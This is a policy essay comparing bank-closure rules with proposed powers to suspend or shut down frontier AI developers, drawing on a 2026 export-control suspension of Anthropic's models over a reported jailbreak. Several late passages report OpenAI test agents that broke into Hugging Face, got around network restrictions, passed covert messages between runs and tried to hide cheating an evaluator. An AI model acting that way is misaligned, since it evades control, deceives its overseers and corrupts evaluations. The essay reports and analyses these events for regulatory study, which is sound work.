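Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated the cost of delay in closing troubled US banks after 2007. They compared the actual closures of 433 commercial banks by regulators between 2007 and 2014 with what would have happened under an earlier trigger for closure. Delay could have cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the $49.8 billion that the FDIC expected to lose, which is up to $43 million for the average bank.

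The earlier trigger used a stricter measure of capital that counted bad loans sooner. By this measure, the average bank's capital fell to 2 percent between 12 and 18 months before regulators closed it. The official ratios still looked better, so regulators had not necessarily ignored the warning.

Cole and White's figure is an upper estimate and covers only banks that eventually failed. A stricter trigger might also have closed some banks that would have recovered. Verner (2026) notes in *Supervising Failing Banks* that critics blame supervisors both for costly delay and for restricting credit too much, so a regulator cannot avoid criticism by acting earlier.

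### A rule with a deadline

After the thrift crisis, Congress tried to make the threat of closure credible by limiting regulators' discretion. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 introduced prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take set steps as a bank's capital falls. The table gives the main steps for an ordinary bank, with capital measured as a percentage of total assets. Banks must also meet ratios that give risky assets more weight.

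| Category | Capital ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to accept brokered deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must normally submit a plan to restore its capital within 45 days. It cannot pay dividends, and its growth is limited |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must order further steps, such as selling new shares, merging with another bank or replacing managers |
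| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | The regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, or to justify another course |

The last category uses tangible equity, a slightly different measure of capital. A conservator runs the bank hoping to save or sell it, while a receiver winds it up.

The regulator and the FDIC can agree to depart from the 90-day deadline if another course would protect the insurance fund better, but they must reconsider that decision every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised after about nine months, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank is solvent, following its plan and improving its earnings, and the heads of both agencies certify that they do not expect it to fail.

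Closing a bank when its capital falls to 2 percent of its assets is meant to protect the insurance fund. A bank with $1,000 million of assets would still have $20 million more than it owed, so its sale could in principle repay everyone. Closing it then would also give the owners less time to gamble with other people's money. Both benefits depend on the bank's accounts being accurate.

#### What happened in 2008

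Regulators closed hundreds of banks after 2007, but the $49.8 billion cost shows that the 2 percent cushion was often gone by the time they acted. A regulator could also help a bank avoid the rule. In May 2008, the regulator of IndyMac, a California lender, let it record $18 million of new capital as if the money had arrived before the end of March. This kept the bank well capitalised on paper, so it could still accept brokered deposits. IndyMac failed in July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion.

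The largest banks mostly escaped the rule because their official ratios never fell far enough. Citigroup counted as well capitalised when the government rescued it in November 2008. Washington Mutual also met that standard on the day regulators closed it. They closed it because it was running out of cash after depositors had withdrawn more than $16 billion in ten days.

#### What happened in March 2023

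Silicon Valley Bank did not break the capital rule either. At the end of 2022, it had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let it exclude these losses from its capital. The Yale Journal on Regulation likened the bank to a bond fund with a smaller loan book attached, with the bonds carried at "regulatory accounting values". The bank's official capital ratio stayed healthy, so it never triggered prompt corrective action.

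A 90-day deadline would in any case have been too slow for the run that followed. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March and Signature Bank, in New York, two days later. Shareholders lost their investments, but the government protected all depositors, even those with balances above the insurance limit, so the threat of losses was credible for shareholders but not for large depositors.

*Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* models a regulator who watches worried depositors withdraw money and must decide when to step in. In this model, fast intervention cannot both minimise the public's losses and be the best policy overall. A rule designed only to protect the insurance fund may therefore close some banks too soon, even if the regulator measures their condition correctly.

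Prompt corrective action can stop a regulator from ignoring a low capital ratio, but it cannot make the reported ratio accurate. In both crises, the most expensive delays came before the reported ratio fell, when the rule did not yet require anyone to act.

### Where waiting helped

In 1986, federal regulators began letting some farm and energy banks operate with less capital than the rules normally required. Falling crop and oil prices had hurt these banks. To qualify, a bank generally needed capital of at least 4 percent of its assets and a plan to rebuild that capital. It also had to show that its problems came from the local economy, not from mismanagement or excessive dividends.

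About 300 banks entered the programme. Roughly two-thirds survived as independent banks, about a fifth failed, and the rest merged without the FDIC's help. This is a good result for troubled banks, but the entry rules excluded the worst ones. Many of the survivors might also have found buyers if regulators had closed them.

The entry rules made waiting less dangerous. A bank with 4 percent capital still had its own money to lose, so its owners had less reason to gamble for resurrection. The bank also had to show that the cause of its trouble was outside its control, so leniency was less likely to encourage carelessness at other banks. The regulator still needed reliable information to apply these tests. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* accepts that occasional forbearance can be worthwhile under sophisticated regulation, but recommends less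 discretion where information is worse and officials' or bankers' interests are more likely to conflict with the public's.

Limits on new risk also mattered. Like the thrifts, savings banks insured by the FDIC held old mortgages that paid too little interest in the early 1980s. From 1982, the FDIC gave 29 of these banks promissory notes that counted as capital, and most never needed further help. Interest rates soon fell, which restored much of their income.

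The thrifts benefited from the same fall in interest rates. But their assets grew by more than half between 1982 and 1985, as many moved into property development and other unfamiliar business. Lower rates could reverse losses on the old mortgages but not on the new loans. The two groups differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that growth limits would have saved the thrifts, but it suggests that staying open longer helps a troubled firm only if it does not create new losses in that time.

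Another check on a troubled bank's value is whether it can raise private capital. In May 2009, American regulators published the results of tests on the 19 largest bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in additional capital within six months. Nine did so without new government money, mostly by selling shares or businesses and by persuading investors to exchange other claims for ordinary shares, while the tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed public money. The Treasury had promised to cover any shortfall, which made private investors more willing to take part, so this was not a pure test of the banks' own value.

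By asking for new money, the regulator can also learn how much the owners think the franchise is worth. Suppose a bank needs $50 million to meet its capital requirement. Owners who expect future profits worth $80 million today will put in the money if they have it or can raise it, but owners who expect only $30 million will refuse, whatever they have told the regulator about the bank's prospects.

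## Can governments halt an AI developer, and what happened when one did?

Governments can take a frontier model off the market. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for more than two weeks. The department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. No US law yet gives officials specific power to stop a model because it is dangerous. Anthropic's ownership did not change and it kept selling its other models, so the suspension put much less of its franchise value at risk than a closure would have.

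### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave a small group of partners Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It reached them because, under American rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export wherever that person is.

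American customers were still allowed to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the restriction the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

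On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did in the meantime. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, to deal with the weakness that had worried the government. It also promised to:

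- give the government earlier access to its most capable models, so that officials can test them before release
- tell officials quickly about serious attempts to get round its safeguards
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a common, voluntary safety standard for the industry.

Anthropic presents these as commitments and says some continue work it was already doing. The government may have obtained more through the order than a repaired safeguard.

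### Was the order justified?

The government feared that hostile users could jailbreak Fable 5, that is, get past its safeguards. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to do this for some security tasks.

Officials could reasonably argue for acting quickly on such a report. By Anthropic's own account, the model underneath Fable 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and its safeguards keep the public from using that ability. If officials hear that one safeguard has failed, they cannot know at once whether the others will hold. Stopping access for a few weeks may seem less harmful than wrongly assuming that they will.

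Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and exposed only what users could already get elsewhere. It later tested several less capable models, including some from competitors, and found they could identify the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to protect anyone. Anthropic also objected that perfect resistance to jailbreaking is probably impossible today, so applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

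Almost all the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had just filed for a stock market listing. The company says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. This supports Anthropic's case, but it is Anthropic's account of the testers' view. The directive gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse.

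The two sides were also already disputing the military use of Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated after the order, posting that events kept proving his department right to have thrown Anthropic out. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. None of this shows that officials acted out of hostility. But a developer that suspects they did may conclude that it should stay on good terms with the government, which is a different lesson from making safer models.

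### What did the suspension cost Anthropic?

Anthropic does not appear to have published a figure for the sales it lost, but the loss was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and customers could use older models such as Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter averaged about $127 million a day, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. If the suspension cut sales by a tenth, the company lost about $230 million, roughly 0.02 percent of investors' May valuation of $965 billion.

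Some of the damage lasted longer. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work, which annoys customers. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every internal tool that depended on the two models and prepare to switch. A customer that has done this can leave more easily next time, which reduces Anthropic's franchise value.

Investors also had to consider that the government might issue another such order. Fortune (2026) warned the day after the order that investors might doubt whether Anthropic could stay at the frontier if officials kept singling out its models.

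The market evidence is thin because Anthropic's shares did not yet trade publicly. *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5* reports that a contract for betting on the company's value fell 3.7 percent. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the plausible low for Anthropic's valuation over the next 90 days at about $627 billion during the ban, and raised it towards $720 billion after the government lifted the ban. Its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's estimates and do not measure any actual loss. Anthropic listed in November at about the central estimate.

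Even the 3.7 percent fall would be a weak deterrent. A franchise worth $1,000 billion would lose $37 billion. A developer that could gain $20 billion from a risky release, and feared only a suspension like this one, would hold back only if it thought the chance of suspension was above 54 percent. A longer order, or one that covered all of a company's models, would deter it much more.

### What governments can already do

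#### In Europe

The European Commission has the clearest standing power. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union.

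The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 but does not appear to have ordered any frontier model off the market.

The fine alone would not stop a very profitable release. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, and the largest fine the Commission could impose in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion, much less than the $20 billion gain in the earlier examples. Losing the European market would hurt more, though the developer could still sell everywhere else.

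#### In the United States

American powers over AI developers vary by state. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier safety, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a bill before Congress would move the subjects they cover to the federal level. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the state laws require developers to publish safety plans but don't ensure that the plans are good enough.

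The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the government no new power to halt a developer. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though a company that broke its promises would risk its reputation and its relations with the White House.

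Those relations may matter more than the text. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August, claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI names no cases in the paper and is arguing for a new law. But after June, every developer knows that the government can follow an informal request with a binding order.

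Export controls are also hard to challenge in court, because the law behind them exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual judicial review. They are poorly suited to some dangers, since barring foreigners from using a model doesn't stop an American criminal from misusing it or keep the model from escaping its developer's control during testing. The Fable 5 order reached American users only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans.

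### Proposals for a power to stop a model

#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover the model's development, its use inside the company and its sale.

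A catastrophic risk under the bill is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
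- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too immediate. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. After that, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days. Each renewal can last up to 90 days and requires a new finding.

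Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer meets them, and must answer any request to lift it within 14 days. In June, Anthropic had to work out from conversations what would satisfy the government.

The bill's weak point is court review. Except for constitutional claims, a developer could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order. An order served on 12 June could therefore have lasted until 27 July without a judge examining the evidence. The Fable 5 controls ended after 18 days, so even under this bill a court might never have considered whether they were justified.

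The June order might not have met the bill's test, though. Anthropic argues that other models on sale could do the same things. If so, Fable 5 offered little help that was "not publicly available". The government could reply that Fable 5 might still contribute materially to an attack. The bill's separate exception for public information also does not cover information that people can get only from another AI model.

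The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue if they tried. This would discourage another improvised order, but a future administration might avoid the rule by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

A company that defies an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would take little more than 5 percent of each day's revenue. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could also face a more serious criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison, which would matter to an executive who owns too little of the company to worry about its fines.

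Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent. Under the July text, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety work. The bill would fine a company that refused the assessment or misreported its response, but it sets no specific fine for declining to make a recommended fix. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only once the danger was present or impending, when it may be hardest to stop.

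#### ARI's plan

ARI would bring in a judge much sooner. Senior officials named in the law could order a developer to halt work on a model, recall it or add particular safeguards. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

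ARI's proposal also addresses part of Fathom's complaint. Each developer's safety plan would have to state in advance the conditions under which the developer must stop, and government examiners would check whether those conditions had been met. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they settled it. ARI models the examiners' role on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks.

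| | Who decides | What they must find | How long the order lasts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order of June 2026 | Commerce Department | A national security concern | Until the government lifts it (18 days in this case) | Little ordinary court review |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | Department hearing, then a federal court after a final order |
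| ARI's plan | Senior officials named in law | Present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours unless the government goes to court | A court decides on any extension, with normal appeals |

None of these powers would let a government remove a developer's owners or appoint someone else to run the company, as American regulators can with a failing bank. But a FRONTIER Act order suspending a model would normally also cover new versions of it and later models trained largely on it. If the Secretary kept renewing such an order against a company's best model, the company might lose much of its franchise while its owners technically kept control.

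The FRONTIER Act says the Secretary "may" issue an order, whereas prompt corrective action in banking requires the regulator to act. A developer could therefore still hope for leniency. ARI's stopping conditions are closer to the banking rule, provided examiners can measure whether a developer has triggered them.

#### What developers propose

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". ARI notes that Google and OpenAI have also published plans for federal legislation.

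Anthropic's detailed offer after the Fable 5 dispute mostly concerns testing. Government evaluators would examine a new model and its safeguards before release, but under the voluntary version the company would still decide whether to release it. The offer gives officials no power to block a release, so it does not specify how long a hold could last or how the company could appeal.

The company is also drafting a shared method for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak would score higher if it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools lack, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. An agreed score could have narrowed the argument in June, because both sides would have had to say which of these criteria they disputed. The Secretary could also use the method under the FRONTIER Act, which requires the Secretary to apply any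 relevant published methods before making a final finding. But companies that help write the method have an interest in making severe ratings rare, so the government would need to check it independently.

#### Kill switches and bans

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems. The department would first have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

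The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in but might not have covered it. The bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, while the break-in involved an unreleased model and began inside a test. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which could exclude a new model if regulators count each model as a separate system.

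The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Pausing all developers would remove the fear of losing ground to an American rival, but it would also stop careful ones. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research and getting into secured systems without permission. Some existing models can do both, so the ban's scope would depend largely on how many criteria a model had to meet.

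### Will Congress pass any of them?

Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act by the start of December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities from January of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

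Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The July text would stop states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), an outline that Trahan released on 19 November would instead leave stronger state laws in place. The full revised text had not been published ten days later, so the emergency powers could change too.

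Some members want to act before the current Congress ends. Lieu wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act by then, and Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hope to approve their own AI bill before 3 January. That bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to develop and test safety rules.

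## Should a valuable but unsafe developer be allowed to keep operating?

A regulator should let an unsafe developer keep operating only while the value of waiting exceeds the expected harm. If the harm could be irreversible, even a tiny monthly risk can outweigh the value of a very successful company. But closing the company loses whatever a repair would have saved. When the fault might be repairable, it is usually better to order the company to stop the dangerous work and let it stay in business, as long as the order also covers work inside the company.

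### The choice for one more month

Suppose inspectors find a serious fault in a developer's safeguards. The regulator can close the company today, or let it run for another month and close it then if the fault remains. Waiting is better if

b + qC > hD

where:

- b is the benefit of another month of operation to customers and owners.
- q is the probability that the developer repairs the fault during the month.
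- C is the value that closure would destroy.
- h is the probability that the extra month leads to a disaster that closure would have prevented.
- D is the external harm from that disaster.

In this example, b is $5 billion, q is 5 percent, C is $500 billion and D is $10,000 billion. The 5 percent chance of saving $500 billion is worth $25 billion on average, and adding b brings the value of waiting to $30 billion. That is 0.3 percent of D, so the regulator should wait only if h is below 0.3 percent a month.

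C differs from the developer's market value because cash and chips remain after a closure, and a buyer may keep much of the business going. If rivals could serve most of the customers within weeks, C might be only $100 billion, and the limit would fall to 0.1 percent.

Most of the value of waiting comes from the chance that the developer will fix the fault. If the developer has no idea how, q is zero and the limit falls to 0.05 percent. The regulator should therefore lower its estimate of q after each month in which the developer tries and fails.

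The regulator should also look beyond a single month. If q stays at 5 percent and h at just under 0.3 percent, a regulator that keeps waiting for the repair accepts about a 6 percent chance that the disaster comes first. Waiting is still just worth it on these numbers, but it is a much larger concession than the monthly figure of 0.3 percent suggests.

### When nobody can undo the harm

Human extinction would be permanent, whereas a country could eventually recover from $10 trillion of damage. Even at $1 million a life, far less than American agencies use to evaluate safety rules, eight billion deaths would count as a loss of $8 quadrillion. The limit on h would then be about 1 in 270,000 a month, without counting any future generations.

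Some people in the industry think the risk is much higher than that. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. A 10 percent chance over a decade averages about 0.09 percent a month across all developers. If one company accounted for only a tenth of this, C would have to be about $14 trillion to justify letting it run for another month. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgment that nobody can test, and closing one company would prevent little of this danger if its rivals carried on.

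Uncertainty about h makes the case for waiting weaker than it looks. Suppose inspectors think there is a 90 percent chance that h is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 5 percent. A regulator that relies on the likelier figure will wait, because 0.1 percent is well below the limit of 0.3 percent. But the regulator should not wait, because the average is 0.59 percent, which makes the expected harm $59 billion.

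Closure is also hard to reverse. If the regulator later learns that h was only 0.1 percent, the staff and customers will already have left. Suspending the dangerous work avoids both mistakes. The table compares the options for this uncertain case, with C and D as before.

| $ billion | Month's benefits | Expected value of repair | Expected harm | Net gain over closing today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
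| Keep operating | 5 | 25 | 59 | −29 |
| Suspend the model everywhere | 0 | 25 | 0 | +25 |
| Suspend sales only, leaving half the risk | 0 | 25 | 29.5 | −4.5 |

A full suspension is the best choice here, and it also gives inspectors time to find out how large h is. A suspension that stops sales but leaves the model running inside the company is slightly worse than closure. The table assumes that a repair is equally likely in every row and that the developer can pay its staff without the model's revenue. A company short of cash might not survive a suspension.

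### Would closing one company make people safer?

The strongest practical argument for letting an unsafe developer keep operating is that closing it would send its customers to a less careful rival. Suppose closure removes a monthly risk of 0.5 percent, but the customers and money that rivals gain raise the risk from them by 0.3 percentage points. Closure then reduces the monthly risk by only 0.2 percentage points, which is below the limit in the first example, so the regulator should wait.

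This argument is much weaker if the same standard applies to every developer. In a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November, Amodei suggested letting the government stop a company from training or releasing a model. He argued that only a law could make every company comply, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less capable. This is plausible for companies that depend on copying, but less so for those that make their own advances.

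Closure would also scatter the people who best understand the dangerous model. Some would join rivals, bringing knowledge of both safety and how to build powerful models. There seems to be no good evidence on which would matter more. A new owner or manager could keep the team together, so this is a better argument against liquidating the company than against removing its owners.

A model may remain usable after its developer closes, because anyone with enough chips and a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. Closing the company would not recover a stolen copy and could leave the original unguarded. The regulator must therefore decide who will hold the weights before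 it closes the company.

Tolerance makes most sense when the developer can fix the fault, as Anthropic did with its new classifier during the Fable 5 suspension. But companies sometimes fix a symptom and miss the cause. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI tried to stop the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in from communicating by rebuilding the service they had used and wiping their message board. The agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. A regulator should therefore base q on independent tests, not on the developer's assurances.

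The threat of closure may tempt a developer to gamble, as some insolvent thrifts did, because it no longer has a secure future to protect by being careful. It might rush out a risky model to impress investors before the regulator acts. The regulator can reduce this danger by freezing new training and releases when it threatens closure. It should not promise that the developer will survive whatever happens, because the owners would then no longer risk losing the franchise.

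### What makes tolerance dangerous

A valuable developer gets more leniency under the one-month rule. If C doubles to $1,000 billion, the limit on h rises from 0.3 percent to 0.55 percent, so the regulator would tolerate a fault for which it would close a less valuable company. This leniency may be sensible once the fault exists, but developers can anticipate it. A company can make itself harder to close by becoming essential to hospitals, banks and government departments, and it then has less reason to avoid faults.

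Bank regulators face the same problem when owners expect a rescue. One remedy is to set the limit in advance, at the same level for every developer. Governments could also reduce C directly, for example by requiring hospitals to have a second AI supplier ready.

Any fixed limit requires a way to measure what is being limited. Bank regulators have capital ratios, which often make banks look safer than they are but are calculated by agreed rules. There is nothing similar for h. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several outside assessors the same access as employees and averaging their estimates of each company's risk. It admits that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use such subjective judgments against a company it disliked.

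The assessors might also disagree widely. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during a rapid takeoff. He contrasts it with a forecasting group's estimate of a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and with surveys of AI researchers whose median answers were 5 to 10 percent. The estimates cover different periods and events, but when figures are this far apart, their average depends mostly on whom the government chose to ask.

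Harm can also begin long before a release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's internal training and testing. Between May and July 2026 they got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its importance only after an audit in July.

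A regulator that controls only releases could leave the most dangerous models running. According to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. Amodei confirmed parts of this account and said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. He also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The pause would give inspectors time to examine a model before it can affect its successors, though it may be too short to find a well-hidden fault.

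### Are AI developers too big to fail?

Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) cites a 2010 explanation of bank rescues by Ben Bernanke, then head of the Federal Reserve. He said governments rescue a too-big-to-fail bank because its disorderly collapse would cost the economy far more than preventing it.

A government can allow a valuable AI developer to keep operating through two different decisions. A *rescue from insolvency* uses public money to keep a company going when it cannot pay its debts. *Tolerance of unsafe conduct* lets a company break a safety standard, even if it is highly profitable. A government that rescues an insolvent company can take the owners' shares in return, so the prospect of a rescue need not make them careless. Tolerance lets the owners keep their shares, so it directly weakens deterrence.

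Trout estimated in 2025 that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably bankrupt several AI start-ups. Anthropic could pay that today from its $250 billion of cash, but an accident that left it with a liability of $500 billion would probably ruin it, and its owners might then ask for both money and leniency.

#### Would a government pay?

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. She soon backed away from the idea, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* quotes Altman as saying that "the market, not the government, will deal with it" if OpenAI's bets fail. The article also reports that OpenAI had asked the White House for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand industrial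 capacity.

Weeks later, Sacks himself gave a reason for rescuing the industry, if not a particular company. He wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he added, according to Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*.

Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains from seeming too big to fail even if no rescue comes. Politicians become reluctant to withdraw their support, and investors are reassured by the belief that the government stands behind the company. But he doubts that OpenAI would get a bailout. AI developers employ few people compared with the carmakers that the US government rescued in 2008 and 2009, and other companies could use their data centres and hire their engineers. The industry is also unpopular, and a crash would cast doubt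 on the claim that AI is vital to the country.

Leicht wrote when OpenAI was worth $500 billion, less than half its latest valuation, and the industry's finances have become more interconnected since. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz cites International Monetary Fund figures on 14 deals since 2023. These deals combined about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt with promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If a large developer failed, its suppliers and lenders would suffer losses too.

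The Open Markets Institute replies that technology companies are not like banks and would not spread a crisis in the same way. This argument has some merit. Depositors can empty a bank in a day, while a data-centre contract usually takes months or years to go wrong, so the government would have more time to find new owners for the useful parts of a failed developer.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders accept that the companies may be too useful to lose but oppose rescuing their investors. They would turn the research side into national laboratories and run the computing side like a public utility. If owners expected this, they would still stand to lose their franchise in an insolvency.

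#### Would a government look away?

Leniency is easier to give than money because it needs no vote in Congress and initially costs the Treasury nothing. The Open Markets Institute counts relief from legal obligations as a covert form of bailout. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes a draft resolution by progressive House members, who want Congress to refuse both money and "exceptional regulatory support". But the resolution concerns companies facing financial collapse, so it would not cover a profitable developer with unsafe models.

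A case at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use, looks more like leniency than rescue. In November 2026, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after a scandal that raised questions about export violations. Common Dreams reports that Trump also strongly implied that Huang would not be prosecuted. The company's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion in a day. Critics took the episode as a sign that Nvidia had become too important to discipline. However, Nvidia isn't a frontier developer, and a single episode involving a friend of the president is weak evidence about AI policy.

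The government may also become a part-owner of the companies it regulates. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump answered "I might" when *TIME* asked about such investments, and that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Notes from the Circus' *The Doomsday Moat* objects that any restriction reducing OpenAI's revenue would then reduce the value of a public asset.

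The government's financial stake alone should not sway a regulator much. At OpenAI's latest valuation, a 5 percent stake is worth $62.5 billion. If a suspension cut the share price by 4 percent, the government would lose $2.5 billion, far less than the expected harm in the one-month example. Political embarrassment may influence the regulator more, particularly if the government has promised to pay the public from the company's profits.

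### Between tolerance and closure

| Measure | Who loses value | Does the danger stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one model | Owners lose its sales, and customers lose the service | For that model, if the order covers internal use and nobody has copied it |
| Cap the developer's risk | Owners and customers, through slower progress | It falls to the cap, if assessors can measure it |
| Tighten restrictions in steps | Owners lose little at first and more later | Only if the early steps come in time |
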